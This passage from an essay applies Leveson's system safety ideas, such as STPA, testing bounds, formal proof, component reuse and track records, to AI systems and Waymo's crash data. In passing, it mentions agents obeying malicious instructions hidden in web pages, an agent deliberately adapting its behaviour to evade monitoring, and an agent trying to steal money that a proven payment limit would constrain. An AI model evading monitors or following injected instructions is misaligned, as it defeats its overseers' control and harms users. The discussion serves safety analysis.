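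How much authority a model has still depends on people. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) shows this with a much simpler model, a linear regression that warns doctors in the Netherlands when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Officially, the model only advises. If a hospital requires doctors to use it, it starts to constrain their decisions, and the paper then treats it as a controller. The same model can therefore have different roles in different hospitals.

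Defenders of model-level testing can also point out that somebody has to test a general-purpose model before its uses exist. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models underpin products in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. The range of uses makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Rismani and colleagues met this problem with text-to-image platforms. "Use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for deciding whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they analysed the making and publishing of a particular storyboard instead. This narrower analysis helps the artist but doesn't tell the developer what to do before releasing the model.

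It makes sense for developers to measure properties that matter in almost every system, such as whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and for each customer to analyse the hazards of its own system. The developer's results would then be like a valve's pressure rating, which is needed to analyse a chemical plant properly but can't show that the plant is safe. Dobbe's advice to use simpler models remains sound where a customer needs to understand a component better than anyone understands a large language model.

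Alignment research raises another difficulty for Kroll and colleagues. They class it as work on the performance of a component, but much of it concerns what an AI system should do. That is a question about requirements, which Leveson blames for most software accidents. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for an objective that is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. The health-care algorithm is a very clear example. Alignment researchers also study goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training data but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. This looks more like a coding error, because the developers may have specified the right goal.

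Alignment researchers and system safety engineers share more concerns than Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. But a safety engineer starts with the losses to prevent in a particular system and derives requirements from them, while an alignment researcher often starts with the intentions of a developer or user. A model can match those intentions perfectly and still cause harm if the developer or user has misunderstood the setting, as the people who chose cost as a target did.

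### Existential risk

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself. They think scenarios about future inventions distract from how harm arises in real systems, and that people who promote these scenarios ignore the lessons of safety science.

Leveson's methods don't require this position. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) include human extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control among the losses an analysis could start from. They chose STAMP because it already explains accidents as a loss of control, and they compiled prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes in each part of a control loop. Their worked example is a more ordinary case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

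They do not address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable systems. They say it is an open question whether their framework could apply to AI more intelligent than people, and that no evidence on this can exist yet. Their work shows that an analyst can include extinction in an STPA list of losses, but it does not help estimate how likely extinction is.

### What STPA studies of AI have found

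Interest in using STPA on AI has spread beyond research papers. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University presented STPA in a webcast as a way to build stronger assurance for systems that include AI (SEI, 2026).

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: the sepsis warning, a learning algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image platforms. Most of its steps carried over. The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, and it turned up problems such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin or a developer who sets a safety filter's threshold badly. Other steps needed more adaptation:

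- The list of losses had to include harms such as lost privacy or creativity, as well as death and injury.
- The diagrams had to allow for an AI system that changes roles, like the sepsis warning.
- The causes had to include changes in the AI itself, since retraining or an update can leave old safeguards behind.

The paper also reports a missing feedback loop that no test of a finished model would reveal. Developers often use datasets that other people collected for another purpose, and they have no way to tell those people about problems.

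*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to perform STPA. The resulting list of hazards includes an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that influences the analysis. Most of these concern the software and staff around the model.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and a related method to a coding agent inside their generic AI company. They found that slow monitoring or approval procedures can delay a correct decision to stop an agent until it is too late. Safeguards tuned to one model may not suit its replacement, and small, reasonable exceptions can weaken several safeguards at once. They argue that tests of the model alone would have missed these problems.

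These results are candidate hazards. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They think other analysts would plausibly have produced a different list. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but ask whether it needs changes for systems that developers specify through examples instead of step-by-step instructions. They also worry that people will assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

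Strategic behaviour by the AI is a harder problem. Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, FRAM, to look for ways that normal variation in everyday work can add up to a hazard. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption, and engineers have to study the model itself to find out whether an agent is likely to do so.

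## Tests, proofs, reuse and track records as evidence that AI is safe

Misconception 4 in Leveson's 2020 column for Communications of the ACM is that "Software Can Be Shown to Be Safe by Testing, Simulation, or Standard Formal Verification". AI developers offer tests as evidence of safety, and their customers often rely on how well a model has worked elsewhere.

### Testing

Leveson argues that nobody can test software exhaustively. Testers would have to try every input, including invalid and mistimed ones, and every possible sequence of inputs, as well as cover every internal state. TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, has about 10⁴⁰ possible states by one estimate. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years. The system's surroundings also change, from the weather to the policies under which people use it.

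Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. They read text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ prompts of only eight tokens.

Testers can estimate how often a system fails by sampling inputs, as pollsters sample voters. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. Ten thousand clean conversations are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would have about 300 failures a day.

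An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, contains figures that match the 3/n rule. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which requires 300,000 failure-free demands for the highest safety level. Under the rule, that limits the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 demands.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the bound holds only if testers draw their cases at random from an accurate picture of real use and judge every result correctly. Suppose a model always gives a wrong answer about one drug, and one in 20,000 test conversations mentions that drug. The model has about a 61 percent chance of getting through 10,000 test conversations without a failure. If a clinic then uses the model and one in ten of its conversations is about that drug, the failure rate will be 10 percent, more than 300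 times the bound.

An attacker invalidates the bound more directly, because the calculation assumes that inputs arrive by chance, and an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail and then repeats them. Developers use red-teaming to look for such inputs, but finding none doesn't give the same kind of bound, because the next attacker may search differently.

Leveson considers wrong requirements a bigger problem than the number of inputs, and even exhaustive tests would not reveal them. Ten thousand accurate cost predictions from the health-care algorithm would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

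### Can software risk have a probability?

Leveson wants engineers to stop pretending that probabilistic estimates of safety "have anything to do with reality". Her 2011 book describes a chemical plant with two relief valves, where an operator was supposed to open the backup if the main valve stayed shut. It did, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had opened, so the operator left the backup closed and the system exploded. The light showed only that power had reached the valve. The plant's analysts had assumed that both valves were unlikely to fail together but had not considered a wiring mistake. Leveson comments that if the analysts had noticed the mistake, they should have fixed it rather than given it a probability.

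She also praises SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its inspectors want evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, and they don't accept probabilistic risk assessments. Leveson reports that the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years before the programme, and has lost none certified under it. Kroll and colleagues count one loss, the *Scorpion* in 1968, after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Leveson's count excludes the *Scorpion* because the Navy had not certified it. This case for SUBSAFE is a comparison of accident rates. Leveson accepts such rates when they come from counting losses, but objects to calculating them in advance from the parts.

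Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), defend using probabilities to express how often a program may fail. They argue that probabilities are needed because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the remaining faults are. This holds even though a program is deterministic, meaning that if it fails once on a particular input in a particular state, it will always fail there until someone fixes it. The argument is even easier to make for language models, because their output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

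Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual calculations assume the same chance of success on every run. They imagine a program that works 65,535 times and then fails because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks could have similar problems, because an early mistake in its notes may do harm only weeks later. Thousands of short test conversations would not reveal this.

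Both sides have a point. The relief-valve analysts' estimate was wrong because it left out a cause, but that doesn't make such probabilities meaningless. Littlewood and Strigini show that a failure rate makes sense for a given program and pattern of use, but Daniels and Tudor show how easily that pattern can change without anyone noticing.

The dispute matters most when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, they give it only an even chance of running for another n hours without a failure.

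Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers also examine how the software works. Suppose this examination makes them 95 percent confident that the software has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without a failure then make another 10n failure-free hours likely, so 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first 100,000 hours of service. The record from the first year of service can then justify flying a larger fleet in the second. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone understands machine-learning models well enough to start with such confidence that they are free of faults. They would put simpler components around a model to check what it does.

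The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. The best image classifier it cited was right 97 percent of the time on a standard benchmark, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of one in a billion. The committee behind the report concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close this gap. The comparison is crude, since one wrong label doesn't necessarily cause a crash and a car's cameras record the same object many times. But the committee's advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. It recommended that engineers design systems that remain safe when the model is wrong, for instance by adding radar and lidar to cameras. The committee studied physical systems such as cars and medical robots, not chatbots, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

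Aviation experts from NASA, Collins Aerospace, Joby and Merlin were more optimistic at a 2025 panel. They called it a myth that AI systems are inherently unsafe, according to *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* (2025), a notice from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They also called for clear requirements and for assessments of the hazards that each function could create. Leveson could agree with most of this, because she thinks software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. But she would probably dispute their call for probabilistic requirements to guide the design of hardware and software. Their claim that AI isn't inherently unsafe also doesn't show that any particular system is safe.

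### Proof

Leveson objects that formal verification can only show that two formal models agree, and nobody has a complete mathematical model of a physical system such as a chemical plant. She adds that it would have prevented none of the hundreds of accidents she has seen, which she blames on flawed requirements.

Since she wrote this, AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the Claude model proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

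The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. Leveson repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. These proofs do show the absence of certain errors, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

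Another recent project shows how much work such proofs can take and what they can leave out. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The proof shows, among other things, that the kernel does not crash, but not that every program will keep making progress or that one program can't read another's data. It also assumes that the researchers' model of the hardware is right.

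A separate program checks each step of such a proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they still have to trust the statement that the AI proved. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, let agents write proofs about a compression library but controlled the specifications themselves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They write for a company that sells verification services, but their point is close to Leveson's.

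Leveson claims that proofs would not have prevented any of the accidents she studied, but they can still improve security. For example, a proof of memory safety would have ruled out the error behind the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. As AI makes it easier for attackers to find such bugs, removing whole classes of them becomes more valuable.

Anthropic's proofs, however, are about ordinary programs, not Claude's behaviour. To prove a learned model safe, someone would first have to define safe behaviour precisely. The National Academies' committee asks how anyone could formally specify that an image contains a car. In practice, developers specify a model's task through its training data, which can't cover every case. Researchers can prove that some classifiers give the same answer when an image changes by less than a set amount. But the committee found that these methods covered only narrow kinds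 of change and didn't scale to large networks, so verification had to rely on testing.

A safety rule for a chatbot is even harder to write, because whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on what the answer means and what the person already knows. A rule that banned certain chemical names would block a chemistry teacher's questions and miss a description that avoided the names.

Engineers can prove more about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. For example, they could prove that an AI agent's payment tool never sends more than $100 without a person's approval, even if the agent is trying to steal money. The proof would not show that the person reads each request before approving it.

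Bloomfield and Rushby favour checks of this kind, but point out that many of them need AI too. For example, a program that stops a car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise those vehicles first. They consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. These proposals aim to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world.

### Reuse

Like AECL with the Therac-25 and the engineers of Ariane 5, Boeing trusted a system because it had worked in an earlier machine. The system, MCAS, could push down the nose of the 737 MAX airliner, and Boeing had already used a version of it in the KC-46 military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that its success in the tanker was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, while the airliner's relied on one at a time, and pilots did not learn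 about key differences. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A company that builds a medical assistant on a general-purpose model makes a similar argument if it relies on the model developer's test results. The developer tested the model with its own instructions and filters, and perhaps on exam questions. The company may give it different instructions, connect it to patient records and have tired nurses use it. If nobody tells the nurses where the model tends to go wrong, they are in much the same position as the 737 MAX pilots. Even Littlewood and Strigini, who defend the use of probabilities, warn that one usually can't infer from software's clean record in one context that it will work in a similar one.

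The company does have some advantages over Boeing. It can cheaply run thousands of realistic questions through the finished product before any patient depends on it. Other customers may also have already found many of the model's faults, so earlier use is a good source of warnings about what to test, though not a substitute for the tests.

An AI developer can update a model after a customer has tested it. Daniels and Tudor argue that a reliability claim applies only to the tested version, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. A hospital that follows their advice would have to repeat its tests after each update or explain why the change doesn't matter.

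Bloomfield and Rushby compare AI models to "Software Of Uncertain Pedigree", a term for programs whose origins and development are not well enough known. Engineers had methods for using such software in critical systems long before large language models. As with AI, they designed the rest of the system to catch the software's mistakes rather than relying on its good record alone.

### Track records

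In 2020, Leveson observed that driverless cars had been tested on billions of cases in simulators and still had accidents as soon as they reached real roads. She concluded that simulation can show only that engineers have handled the situations they thought of. Her observation doesn't show how often the cars crash, or whether human drivers crash more often.

Much better evidence on this now comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates calculated from police reports and state figures for miles driven. Waymo's largest advantage was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where it had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The confidence interval was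 87 to 99 percent, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

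The first row implies about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the benchmark is right.

The company made this comparison itself, but it used public crash reports and lists them so others can check its work. It limited the benchmark to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, left out freeways, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. It counted every crash that met its criteria, whoever was at fault. It corrected the human figures for unreported minor injuries but not for unreported serious ones, so the comparison may slightly understate the taxis' advantage.

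Leveson's objection to using reliability as evidence of safety applies much less to these figures. They count injuries on real streets, with other drivers and pedestrians, so they measure harm by a whole system in use. They would include a crash in which every part of a Waymo taxi worked as specified but the combination still hurt someone, as well as one that resulted from a bad requirement.

Waymo's record is less conclusive about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. Even if Waymo had driven all 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 11 per billion. That record alone could not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though the large fall in serious injuries makes this likely.

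The average can also hide a fault that affects every car at once. Kroll and colleagues use the example of a faulty update to a popular security program, which in 2024 stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a bad update could cause the same mistake across Waymo's fleet on the same day. A good record with earlier versions of the software would not rule this out or show how the cars will cope with a city whose roads or weather are very different.

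People may also expect driverless cars to do more than improve on the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold reduction in German road deaths would be nowhere near good enough if driverless cars caused the remaining deaths. They think the public may want these cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Waymo's reduction in serious injury crashes is about twentyfold.

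A track record also comes too late to help engineers decide whether a new system should go into use. Waymo describes its crash data as a check after the fact and uses a separate safety case to decide when its cars are ready. Engineers have to look for hazards before the cars carry passengers, and Leveson wants them to concentrate on that work.

A chatbot's safety record is much harder to judge than a self-driving car's. American regulators require Waymo to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, and police reports provide a crash rate for human drivers to compare with. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the harm with the advice, and the developer may never hear about it. It is also unclear what to compare the chatbot with, since the same person might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.
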